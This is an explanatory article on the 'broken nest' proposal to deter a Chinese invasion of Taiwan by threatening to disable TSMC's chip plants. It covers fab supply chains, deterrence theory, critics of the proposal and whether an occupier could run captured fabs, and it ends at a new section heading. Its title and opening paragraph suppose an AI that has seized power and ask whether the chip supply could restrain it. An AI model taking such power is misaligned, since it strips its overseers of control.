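# Threatening to disable Taiwan's chip plants to deter an invasion, and whether people could threaten an AI in the same way

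## Why do Taiwan's chip plants matter in a war over the island?

Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips. Since 2021 some strategists have argued that China would be less likely to invade if it were sure that the chip plants would be useless to it afterwards. Others doubt that China cares enough about the plants to be deterred, or that anyone would go through with disabling them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on the same chips, which raises a similar question about whether people could use the chip supply to restrain an AI that had seized power.

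Beijing regards Taiwan, a self-governing democracy about 80 miles off the Chinese coast, as a breakaway territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells the island weapons but does not say whether American forces would defend it, a policy that diplomats call strategic ambiguity. President Joe Biden departed from that policy several times by saying that they would, but Donald Trump has returned to it. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan would emerge within six years. Mickle's February 2026 New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, reports that many defence planners doubt China could move so quickly.

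### Fabs, foundries and the leading edge

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs up to 30 centimetres across. Its machines build the chips layer by layer, printing each pattern with light and then etching it into the material. A foundry is a company that makes chips that other firms design. Neither Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, nor Apple owns a fab. Both send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry and the main maker of the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data.

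Leading-edge chips are made with the newest manufacturing processes. Chipmakers name each process after a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but the number stopped matching any real part of the chip long ago and now only ranks the generations: 7, 5, 3 and, since late 2025, 2. With each new generation, engineers fit more transistors (the switches that do a chip's computing) into the same area and get more computing from the same electricity. According to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company expects its next process, A14, to use 25 to 30% less power than the 2-nanometre process at the same speed. TSMC classes its processes at 7 nanometres and below as "advanced". These brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, including 3% from the leading-edge 2-nanometre process.

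Only TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States now compete to make chips at or near the most advanced level, partly because doing so is so expensive. TSMC spent $167 billion on plant and equipment and another $30 billion on research over five years, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the same amount of capacity costs substantially more with each new generation. Tom's Hardware estimates in *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* that a 2-nanometre production module able to start about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion.

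Time matters as much. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told analysts in July 2026 that it takes five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and bring it to high volume. Customers also have to commit early, because they must try out test chips and fit their designs to the process. Wei has an obvious interest in discouraging newcomers, but an analyst on the call pointed out that Samsung and Intel remain behind even though Samsung has huge profits from memory chips to spend and Intel has the US government's backing.

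### How much of the supply comes from Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share run from about two-thirds to 99%, and much of the spread comes from what people count. Mickle gives the usual industry figure, 90% of the world's high-end chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said 97% at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, which Mickle notes slightly overstated industry estimates. Bessent had said 99% a few months earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary calls Taiwan 'world's biggest single point of failure'* remarked that he seemed to have forgotten Intel. His figures are best read as a politician's rough approximations of "nearly all" rather than as precise estimates.

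Taiwan's share is lower when market researchers also count older generations of chips. Taipei Times (2023) reported that TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, put Taiwan's share of foundry production at 7 nanometres and below at 80% in 2023 and forecast a fall to 66% by 2026. Plans for new fabs have changed a good deal since that forecast. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to hold 44% of the foundry market in 2026 under the widest definition, "Foundry 2.0", which includes packaging, testing and older processes as well as the newest ones. These figures are compatible, because Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the newest chips, perhaps two-thirds to four-fifths of a broader advanced class, and a smaller part of everything else.

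For AI chips, the evidence is a statement by Wei rather than a count. When an analyst asked him in July 2026 about the different kinds of processor in AI data centres, he answered that "all of them are in TSMC". That includes TSMC's plants outside Taiwan, and Nvidia has committed to buying some chips from those in Arizona. But an AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which mounts the processor next to stacks of fast memory on a shared base. TSMC expected to start work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona only during 2026, according to Reuters' *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*, so AI processors made in Arizona have to go elsewhere for that step. Taiwan's hold on finished AI chips is therefore probably at least as strong as its hold on leading-edge chips in general. Packaging is scarce even in Taiwan, and Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting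 his customers' growth.

The plants also increasingly make chips for AI. TSMC projects that demand for wafers for AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computation for training and running AI models, will have grown elevenfold between 2022 and 2026.

### How far production is moving

TSMC is building more plants abroad than would have seemed likely five years ago, but most of its new plants are in Taiwan. In October 2026 it had nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in progress, 13 of them in Taiwan and five or six overseas, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

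TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process in Taiwan, at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, in the last quarter of 2025. Wang reported from the company's technology symposium, in *TSMC expects global chip revenue to hit US$1.5tn*, that TSMC was increasing 2-nanometre capacity at five factories there during 2026. By the third quarter of that year the process accounted for 8% of wafer revenue, and Wei expects capacity for it and closely related processes to more than double in 2027.

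TSMC's main overseas site is in Arizona. The first fab there has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since the end of 2024, and TSMC expects Arizona's output in 2026 to be 1.8 times its 2025 output. Workers have finished the second fab's building, and volume production at 3 nanometres should start there in the third quarter of 2027. The third fab is due to receive its machines in September 2027, and crews are preparing the site of the fourth, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion, but it has no firm schedule for spending the new money. It has also applied for a tax break on a possible site in Texas, but the application does not commit it to build, and production there would not begin until 2031.

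TSMC's first fab in Japan makes 22- and 28-nanometre chips, which are many generations old. The company has upgraded its plan for the second fab there to 3 nanometres, with production likely around 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026). A plant in Germany will make older kinds of chip for cars and industry.

TSMC's rivals add some capacity outside Taiwan. Intel began mass production of its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in the autumn of 2025, according to a press report reposted on SemiWiki, *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Samsung has spent several years building a fab at Taylor, Texas. Zeng finds that the share of working chips from Samsung's 2-nanometre process is gradually rising, but that its first products are a phone processor and chips for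 mining cryptocurrency, not AI chips for data centres. Elon Musk hopes to start volume production at a new plant, Terafab, in the second half of 2028, but says the date is very uncertain.

American officials have set targets far above what these plants can deliver. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants 40% of leading-edge production in the United States before the Trump administration leaves office, and Trump has spoken of 50% of the chip market. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied to Lutnick that moving 40% of the island's capacity was "impossible", according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economics minister, said he could not arrive at Lutnick's figure by any calculation, since the second Arizona fab would be ready only in 2027 and work on the third had barely begun (UDN, *台積電熊本二廠導入3奈米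 龔明鑫：增加1廠提高先進製程2％海外占比*, February 2026).

Kung's ministry expects Taiwan to have 85% of chipmaking capacity below 5 nanometres in 2030 and the United States 15%, shifting to 80% and 20% by 2036. Kung estimates that the Japanese fab would add only one or two percentage points to the overseas share. These figures seem to cover TSMC's capacity rather than the world's, because they add up to 100% and leave no share for Samsung's plants in South Korea.

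In March 2025, TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of global advanced capacity would fall from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030 (I-Connect007, *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*). TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025) put the United States at 22%, and SemiMedia has since cited a TrendForce estimate of 28%. The Taiwan forecast predates TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona, but little of that money can turn into working fabs by 2030. By either count, more than half of advanced production would still be on the island at the end of the decade.

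The production that stays in Taiwan is also the most advanced. TSMC develops each process in Taiwan and proves it in volume there before sending it abroad, so its overseas fabs lag behind even without a rule requiring it. Arizona will start making 3-nanometre chips almost two years after Taiwan started making the more advanced 2-nanometre ones. If the Texas plant opens in 2031 with 2-nanometre chips, the newer A14 process will by then have been in volume production for about three years. On the day TSMC announced its extra $100 billion for Arizona, Taiwan's government promised to work to keep the company's best technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

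### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese see the industry as a form of protection. The name for this idea, the silicon shield, was in use by 2000. It covers two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that China would hold back from attacking because its own economy needs Taiwanese chips. The second is that the United States would come to Taiwan's defence because it needs them too.

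The claim about China is based on trade. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $100 billion worth of Taiwanese chips in 2021, and a confidential study for the American chip industry, which Mickle saw, estimated that a cut-off would reduce China's output by an even larger percentage than America's. When White House officials warned chip executives of the danger in 2021, the executives asked why Xi Jinping would do something so harmful to his own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told them that they might want to reconsider, since Russia had shown that a country would seize territory despite great economic harm. American export controls have meanwhile barred China from buying many of TSMC's best AI chips, so China has less to lose from an interruption in supply.

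The American claim depends on where the fabs are. Every advanced fab in Arizona makes the United States a little less dependent on the island, which is why Taiwanese politicians closely watch the share of production abroad. When reporters asked Kung in July 2026 whether the expansion would weaken the shield, he pointed to TSMC's plans for 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, according to ANI's *Semiconductor career paths hinge on Taiwan-US production balance*. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that Washington's pressure to move production has made Taiwanese people trust the United States less and doubt the shield more, but that American companies' enormous investments in AI may tie the two countries more closely together. At present the second effect looks at least as large, since demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC can add capacity anywhere.

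The shield gives China a reason to leave working fabs alone, but it offers much less guidance on what happens if China attacks anyway and captures them. Most of the island's chipmaking is around Hsinchu, beside the beaches best suited to a landing. An invader who took the plants intact would control the source of most of the world's leading-edge chips, and some strategists fear that this prospect makes Taiwan a more tempting target. The "broken nest" proposal of 2021 was meant to reduce that temptation by threatening to destroy the fabs.

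### Denial, punishment and spoils

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by changing what they expect to happen if they do. Around 1960 Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, as a steel shutter discourages a burglar who doubts he could get into the shop. For Taiwan this means mines, anti-ship missiles and an army that could stop a landing. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker even if the attack succeeds. A shop uses it when it prosecutes every thief, and governments would be using it if they threatened China with sanctions.

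Denial of spoils deters an attacker by making the prize useless once taken. Some clothes shops attach tags that stain a garment if forced off, so a thief can still take a shirt, and may go unpunished, but cannot wear or sell it. Threatening to disable Taiwan's chip plants works this way if Beijing wants to own and run them. If Beijing wants the island for other reasons and merely buys chips from it, the threat is closer to punishment, and its force depends on how much losing the chips would hurt China compared with the other harm it would suffer in a war.

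The ink tag deters only thieves who know about it before they steal, so the shop has to put up a sign. The ink also ruins the shop's shirt. That is a small loss for a retailer, but Taiwan's loss would be much larger. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, and most of its advanced production is in the fabs that Taiwan would be threatening to disable.

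## What does the "broken nest" proposal say?

The proposal comes from *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued that Taiwan and the United States could make an invasion unattractive to China without threatening a war between great powers. McKinney taught strategy at Air University, which trains US Air Force officers, and Harris is a political scientist at Colorado State University. They opposed a popular American view that Washington should give up strategic ambiguity and promise to fight for the island.

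### The argument

McKinney and Harris think China could probably overrun Taiwan even if American forces came to its defence, because Chinese missiles can now keep those forces at a distance. When President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the region in the 1990s, he made his point, but he also convinced China's leaders to invest heavily in missiles that can hit ships. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told McKinney and Harris that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This is one unnamed person's account of a goal, and it does not show that China could meet it.

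If American forces might lose, a threat to use them is dangerous and hard to believe. Even a victory would be ruinous and leave the United States defending Taiwan indefinitely, and the war could go nuclear. Beijing can see these risks too, and if it concluded that the Americans would stay out, or would fight and lose, the threat would no longer deter it. Sending more forces to the region would start an arms race that the United States could not easily win.

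But Beijing has goals besides Taiwan. The Communist Party has promised to modernise the country by 2035 and to make it a "great modern socialist country" by 2049, and its hold on power depends partly on economic growth and order at home. An invasion that wrecked those plans would not be worth it even if the troops won. McKinney and Harris admit that China might one day invade regardless of the consequences, but they think it would be a mistake to base American policy on the belief that China's leaders are irrational.

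McKinney and Harris want China's leaders to decide that Taiwan is not worth having, as Mao Zedong once did. They cite his conversation with Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, in October 1975. Mao said that Taiwan would return to China in a hundred years, but that he would refuse it if the Americans sent it back at once, because it was "not wantable".

The remark is weaker evidence than they suggest. Mao complained that Taiwan was full of counter-revolutionaries, so his complaint is better evidence that a hostile population deters invasion than that ruined factories do. He also could not have taken Taiwan when he turned it down. In a 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, McKinney said that an invasion fleet would have been sunk in the strait at any time from the mid-1950s to about 2004.

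The article's title refers to a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. Taiwan is the nest in this comparison, and China benefits from trading with it as long as nobody attacks it. An invasion would break the nest, and China could not expect the eggs to stay intact.

### The package

The main threat is that Taiwan would destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. McKinney and Harris expected this to cripple China's high-tech industries during the war and damage its economy for years afterwards. China depended heavily on imported chips. They noted that it made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. Their later work gives 16% for the same year, probably because it includes foreign-owned factories in China.

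Beijing would have to be certain that the fabs would not survive. McKinney and Harris's article therefore suggests an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed, and a public commitment by Taiwan's leaders never to let an enemy have the industry. It cites Sweden's threat to wreck its iron mines in the Second World War as a precedent. Washington and Taipei would also plan to evacuate the engineers who run the fabs. In a podcast about the article, McKinney explained that people can rebuild lost machinery in time, but only if they have the skills. Evacuating the engineers would deprive China of those skills and help other countries replace the lost plants.

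Taiwan, not the United States, would carry out the demolition. Many people misunderstood this, especially after Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned in 2023 that others had suggested American bombing as a deterrent. Harris replied in 19FortyFive's *How Taiwan Can Help to Deter a Chinese Invasion* that bombing the fabs would be a shocking attack on a friend and would amount to declaring war on China.

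The rest of the package would make an invasion costly in other ways:

- **Armed defence.** Taiwan would buy truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, mobile rocket launchers and sea mines.
- **Resistance under occupation.** Its 23.5 million people would prepare for civil disobedience and guerrilla warfare, and might carry the violence to the mainland.
- **Attacks on Chinese fabs.** Taiwan would announce plans to fire missiles at chip plants on the mainland, including one in Shanghai owned by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.
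- **Sanctions.** The United States would prepare a ban on chip exports to China with South Korea and other allies, along with wider economic penalties and political isolation.
- **Nuclear arming of allies.** Washington might signal that an attack on Taiwan would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons.

McKinney and Harris combine these threats with reassurance because they think Beijing also loses something by not attacking, which they call the cost of restraint. This cost rises as Taiwan's people feel less Chinese and American politicians call the island an outpost of the free world, because both give China's leaders less reason to believe that waiting will bring unification. They therefore argue that Washington should say clearly that it has no plans to support an independent Taiwanese state, while still opposing any use of force. It could also withdraw from some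 of its vulnerable bases in Japan, but it should not withdraw forces until the penalties are ready.

"Broken Nest" concedes that none of these penalties would deter China on its own, and claims only that together they "might prove effective". McKinney said in the podcast that the plan could give both sides reason to keep the peace for about ten years, but he did not expect it to settle the dispute.

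McKinney and Harris also accept that destroying the fabs would be enormously expensive for Taiwan, but argue that a war between the United States and China, fought around and above the island, would be far worse. That comparison assumes the package would keep the Americans out of the fighting, which is far from certain. They describe the penalties as non-military, though only the American part is. Taiwanese missiles hitting Shanghai could easily widen a war, and McKinney and Harris acknowledge that China might strike American forces first if it regarded the United States as a participant.

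### Punishment or denial of spoils?

McKinney and Harris call their strategy deterrence by punishment. They count sea mines and anti-ship missiles as punishment too, because they expect these weapons to increase China's losses even if its invasion succeeds.

Destroying the fabs would punish China by cutting off a supplier to its manufacturers. It would also deny China the spoils of invasion, since China would not capture a working chip industry. The authors had both effects in mind in 2021, when they wrote that Taiwan should be "not just unattractive if ever seized by force, but positively costly to maintain".

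If Beijing had no interest in running TSMC, the threat could deter it only through punishment. Chinese factories would run short of chips, and the harm would depend on whether China could make chips itself or buy them elsewhere.

In his 2023 defence of the proposal, Harris argues that a threat to cut off Taiwanese chips has some deterrent value because China's economy needs them. He writes that China does not want Taiwan for its chip industry, since its desire for unification is older than semiconductors. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations cites the same history but concludes that the threat would not deter China, because if it invades, it will already have accepted the economic costs. Harris answers that a leader who will accept heavy losses to take Taiwan will not necessarily accept losses of any size.

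A chip shortage in China is a reason to destroy the fabs only if it would not happen anyway. The United States and its allies could cut off an occupied TSMC from foreign supplies and customers, and China might then run short of chips even if Taiwan left the plants standing. Harris doubts that these countries would maintain the cutoff. He points out that countries were still buying Russian oil and gas 15 months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

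### The "silicon magnet"

In *Deterrence Gap*, a monograph for the US Army War College, McKinney and Harris (2024) argue that the October 2022 US export controls on China's chip industry have made an invasion more likely.

The "gap" is the difference between what it would take to deter China and what is now in place. McKinney and Harris put the chance of a major invasion within ten years towards the upper end of a range from 51% to 80%, with moderate confidence. In a podcast about their monograph, McKinney put it at about 60% or above. By contrast, only 10% of specialists in a 2022 survey thought an invasion likely. McKinney and Harris based their estimate on judgement rather than calculation, but they list nine developments that would show whether they were wrong, such as Chinese leaders talking more about patience.

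"Broken Nest" distinguishes between constraints, which other countries impose on China, and restraints, which come from China's own situation and interests. It argues that only three constraints still have much effect: Taiwan's limited ability to defend itself, the threat of Western sanctions and the possibility of American intervention. China also has less reason to hold back than it used to. Its growth is slowing, and its leaders have less faith that the old diplomatic understandings about "one China" will lead to peaceful unification. They may also want to act before about 2030, when new American bombers and other weapons should begin to reduce China's military advantage.

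China's dependence on Taiwanese chips used to give it another reason to wait. Under the export controls, China would lose less if the plants were destroyed and gain more if it captured them. If it can neither make nor buy the chips it needs, it may decide to seize the plants. McKinney and Harris say that the silicon shield has therefore become a "silicon magnet". They think the United States should have kept China dependent on Taiwanese chips for as long as possible, because preventing a war matters more than gaining a technological lead.

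McKinney and Mark Rosenblatt had already written about the chip plants' appeal to an invader in *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (RealClearPolicy, 2022). They wanted TSMC to build research centres and leading-edge fabs in Japan, Europe and the United States. China would then gain less by seizing Taiwan, and no plants would have to be destroyed, but other countries would also depend less on the island.

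There is little evidence that China's leaders see the fabs as a prize. McKinney and Harris quote two commentators. Chen Wenling, chief economist at a research centre overseen by China's main planning agency, said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Government censors removed the remark. Chen Feng, a columnist, called Taiwan's chip industry a springboard for China's economy. These quotations show that some people in China hold this view, but not that the people who would order an invasion share it.

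"Broken Nest" also understates what China still has to lose. At one point it says the fear of losing TSMC's products is no longer a factor, but its own data show that TSMC's business in China had only halved. A few pages later it says, more cautiously, that the fear will not last much longer.

By 2024 they were also putting more emphasis on armed defence. McKinney told ChinaTalk that China would need to land about half a million soldiers to defeat Taiwan's 169,000 active troops. He applied the three-to-one ratio that American planners used in 1944, when they considered invading the island and decided against it. If Taiwan turned its million or more former conscripts into a real reserve, he said, a successful invasion would become impossible. This approach, deterrence by denial, is hard to reconcile with the 2021 premise that China could probably take Taiwan even against American forces. McKinney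 and Hinck (2025) continue in this direction in *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, drawing on history and war games to argue that a series of modest changes in Taiwan and the United States could reduce the risk of war.

### McKinney's reassessment

In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) returned to the original proposal three years after publishing it. He wrote that one of its two sources was the silicon shield, the idea that Taiwan's chips give other countries a reason to defend it, as Kuwait's oil did for Kuwait. The difference was that by 2021 China needed the chips too.

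The other source was *The Dark Forest*, a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. In Liu's universe, civilisations are so hostile that revealing a planet's location leads to its destruction. Humans try to deter an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the positions of both Earth and the invaders' home world. For Taiwan, the equivalent would be to destroy its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells them, and China has none. In both cases the defenders would suffer as well as the attackers, so it is hard to make the threat credible.

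McKinney sorts the responses to the 2021 article under four rather polemical headings: distortion, denial, disinformation and disavowal. "Distortion" is his name for the objection that China wanted Taiwan long before it had a chip industry. He grants that this is true and that many people say it in good faith, but he thinks it misses the point. China has held off for 75 years because the costs of invading outweighed the benefits, and the chip industry is now part of that calculation.

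McKinney classes as "denial" the argument that destroying the fabs would do too much harm to everyone else. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defence, said in 2023 that destroying them would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would already have caused immense damage. He adds that anyone who wants the fabs to keep running must be willing to buy chips from an occupied Taiwan. Other critics complained that demolition would lock in the worst possible outcome, and he replies that this is what would make the threat effective.

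"Disinformation" refers to a campaign by sources linked to Beijing, which claimed that the United States intended to "blow up TSMC". The campaign usually left out that this would happen only after an invasion, and it ignored the role of Taiwan's own leaders in the proposal. Senior Taiwanese politicians then denounced the supposed American plot. "Disavowal" is the argument that nobody needs to destroy the plants because China could not run them without foreign parts and support. McKinney thinks people who say this almost invite China to take the plants. He expects Chinese engineers would eventually find good enough solutions, as they did with an older kind of lithography.

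McKinney became interested again after Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely and that the Dutch government had run an exercise on using this ability. He considers remote disabling cleaner than physical destruction because it could stop the machines almost simultaneously, with less risk of accidental activation. He also thinks the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. But he warns that China, before invading, could cut the 15 fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. He did not consider OneWeb, the satellite service Taiwan was acquiring, an adequate backup, and it would be easier to jam than Starlink.

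He concludes that remote disabling improves deterrence "on the margin" and that its practical effect is hard to measure. He also expects export controls to weaken the threat over time, because as Chinese companies find substitutes for Taiwanese chips, losing the remaining supply in a war would hurt them less.

McKinney argues that if those efforts fail, the threat becomes more important, because seizing Taiwan's plants might look like China's only way to catch up. The argument then relies less on punishing China and more on denying it the plants, so it matters much more whether Beijing wants them at all. Harris had written only a year earlier that China does not want Taiwan for its chips.

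## Could an occupier run the plants without foreign tools, materials and staff?

McKinney and his critics disagree about whether China could run captured fabs without foreign support. Both may be partly right, since a fab can run for a time on stored supplies and can later make simpler chips than it was built for. How much an occupier got from the plants would depend on how soon each supply ran out and who stayed to run the machines.

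### Following a wafer through the fab

Making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to an OECD estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Most of the steps belong to a cycle that the fab repeats dozens of times. In each cycle, machines lay a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, print a pattern, etch the pattern into the film and check the result.

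The blank wafers would be among the easier inputs to replace. They come largely from two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, but TSMC already buys from several suppliers, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. One large producer, GlobalWafers, is Taiwanese, and Chinese companies make wafers of the same size. TSMC tests every supplier's wafers before relying on them, so a hurried switch would probably ruin some chips, but it would not stop the fab permanently.

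Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make most of the machines that deposit films and etch them. China has competitors, including AMEC, which announced in 2018 that TSMC had approved its etching machine for the 5-nanometre process. However, Nikkei Asia reported in 2025 that TSMC was removing Chinese equipment from its 2-nanometre lines. An occupier would also capture the machines already in the plants, but it would lack replacements for the valves, pumps, seals and power supplies that wear out inside them. Parts made for Chinese machines will not necessarily fit American ones.

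Photoresist comes mainly from Japan, where the major producers are JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu. It usually spoils within months, so a stockpile could not outlast a long embargo. Chinese firms sell photoresist for older lithography machines, but none is known to supply EUV photoresist in volume. South Korea faced a milder version of this problem in July 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports of EUV photoresist and two other chip materials during a diplomatic dispute. Samsung kept its lines running, partly by buying from a Belgian venture in which JSR had a stake. An occupied TSMC could not do the same if Belgium joined the embargo.

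Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, are the hardest equipment to replace. ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, depends on two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the laser. Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, writes in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that ASML relies on more than 100,000 components, many with a single supplier each. An EUV machine makes its light by firing the laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin slowly dirties the mirror that gathers the light, so fabs have to clean or replace parts regularly. An occupier without deliveries could strip some machines to repair others, but would lose capacity each time. The companies do not publish how many months of spare parts a fab keeps.

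Inspection machines, many of them from KLA of the United States, check wafers for faults between steps. They matter because small losses at each step compound. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, about 37% of the chips would survive (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If each step spoiled one in ten thousand, about 90% would survive. A fab with failing inspection machines could process wafers for weeks before anyone discovered that most of the chips were defective.

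Engineers also need software to design a chip, since no one can lay out billions of transistors by hand. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of it, and the United States stopped them from selling to China for a few weeks in 2025. An occupier could manage longer without this software than without photoresist, because TSMC makes its own masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, and keeps the masks for the chips it is producing. In principle, the occupier could keep printing an Nvidia processor without Nvidia's consent. Finishing it as an AI chip would also require stacks of fast memory, which come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

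### Helium, fuel and electricity

The spring of 2026 partly tested how Taiwan's fabs cope with lost supplies. After the United States began bombing Iran, Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its liquefied natural gas and helium. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and flush out chemicals, and nothing else works as well. About a third of the world's helium supply passes through Qatar.

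The first reports were alarming. Taiwan had no national helium reserve, and its chipmakers were beginning to see shortages by the third week of the war, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, LNG*. In April, *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) described the helium supply as a threat to the whole industry. A ceasefire would not have helped immediately, because roughly 200 special containers, worth about $1 million each, were in the wrong place. An analyst quoted by TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, expected the disruption to last at least two months after the strait reopened.

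Even so, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found little effect on chipmakers ten weeks into the war. TSMC had contracts with several suppliers and large stocks. Its equipment also recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, so a given stock lasts five to ten times as long as it would without recycling. IBS Electronics' *Taiwan chip industry urges helium and natural gas stockpiles, backs nuclear restarts* reports that GlobalWafers had enough helium for several years and that South Korean chipmakers had about four months' worth.

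The episode is only a limited guide to an occupation, because the fabs lost one source of one gas and other suppliers were still willing to sell to them. The United States and Canada supplied 46% of the world's helium in 2025, more than Qatar's 33%, and they would presumably cut off an occupied TSMC. Qatar might not, and it already sells helium to China. Fabs had coped with a similar loss in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted the supply of neon, which the lasers in older lithography machines need. Ukraine had supplied around half of the chip industry's purified neon, and fabs got by with stocks, recycling and new suppliers, some of them Chinese.

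Electricity is a more immediate weakness. Taiwan imports at least 95% of its energy, and more than 40% of its power plants burn liquefied natural gas, of which it keeps about 11 days' supply. The government plans to raise the legal minimum to 14 days in 2027, according to The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Chips In Limbo As Middle East War Puts Chokeholds*. A power failure of even a few minutes can spoil partly processed wafers. During a blockade or an invasion, the fabs could lose power and stop well before they ran out of chemicals. After a Chinese victory, power would be a smaller problem than foreign parts, because China could ship coal and gas to the island itself, unless an enemy navy prevented it, but could not supply EUV mirrors.

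### The people who run the machines

TSMC has more than 80,000 employees. Its engineers know the settings for each step in each process, and an occupier could probably find many of those settings on the company's computers. The occupier would have more trouble replacing what the engineers have learned from experience, such as how to tell from a faint pattern of faults which of several hundred machines is causing it.

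TSMC learned how much this knowledge matters when it built its first fab in Arizona. It owned the process and had its suppliers' full support, yet in 2023 it postponed production by about a year because it could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. After they helped set up the fab, its share of working chips reached the Taiwanese level, so the knowledge can be moved if the people who have it are willing to teach it.

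Taiwan's *Business Weekly* estimated in 2019 that more than 3,000 chip engineers had left the island for jobs in mainland China. Liang Mong-song, a former head of research at TSMC, became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2017. These people went for higher pay and interesting work. It is harder to say whether engineers would be as useful under occupation, though those with families in Taiwan might see little choice but to cooperate.

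ASML, Applied Materials and other toolmakers also station their own engineers at TSMC's fabs to install, adjust and repair the machines. Some repairs require software or measurements that only the toolmaker has. These engineers could leave in the first days of a war, and their governments could forbid them to return. In October 2022, the United States similarly restricted Americans from working at Chinese fabs that made advanced chips.

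When CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) asked about an invasion, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said, "Nobody can control TSMC by force." He said a seized factory would become "non-operable" because it relied on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software to diagnose faults. Van Gerven notes in *TSMC chairman* that the interview aired shortly before Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, infuriated Beijing by visiting Taiwan.

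Liu knew the fabs better than almost anyone, but he also wanted to discourage his audience from attacking. He did not say how quickly a fab would fail or whether it would fail completely, and he did not distinguish the newest plants from the older ones, which need no EUV machines. His statement is good evidence that the leading-edge fabs could not keep running as before, but much weaker evidence that an occupier could never make any chips in them.

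### Three Chinese chipmakers that lost foreign support

No one has captured a leading-edge fab, so the closest evidence comes from Chinese companies that American sanctions have cut off from some of their suppliers.

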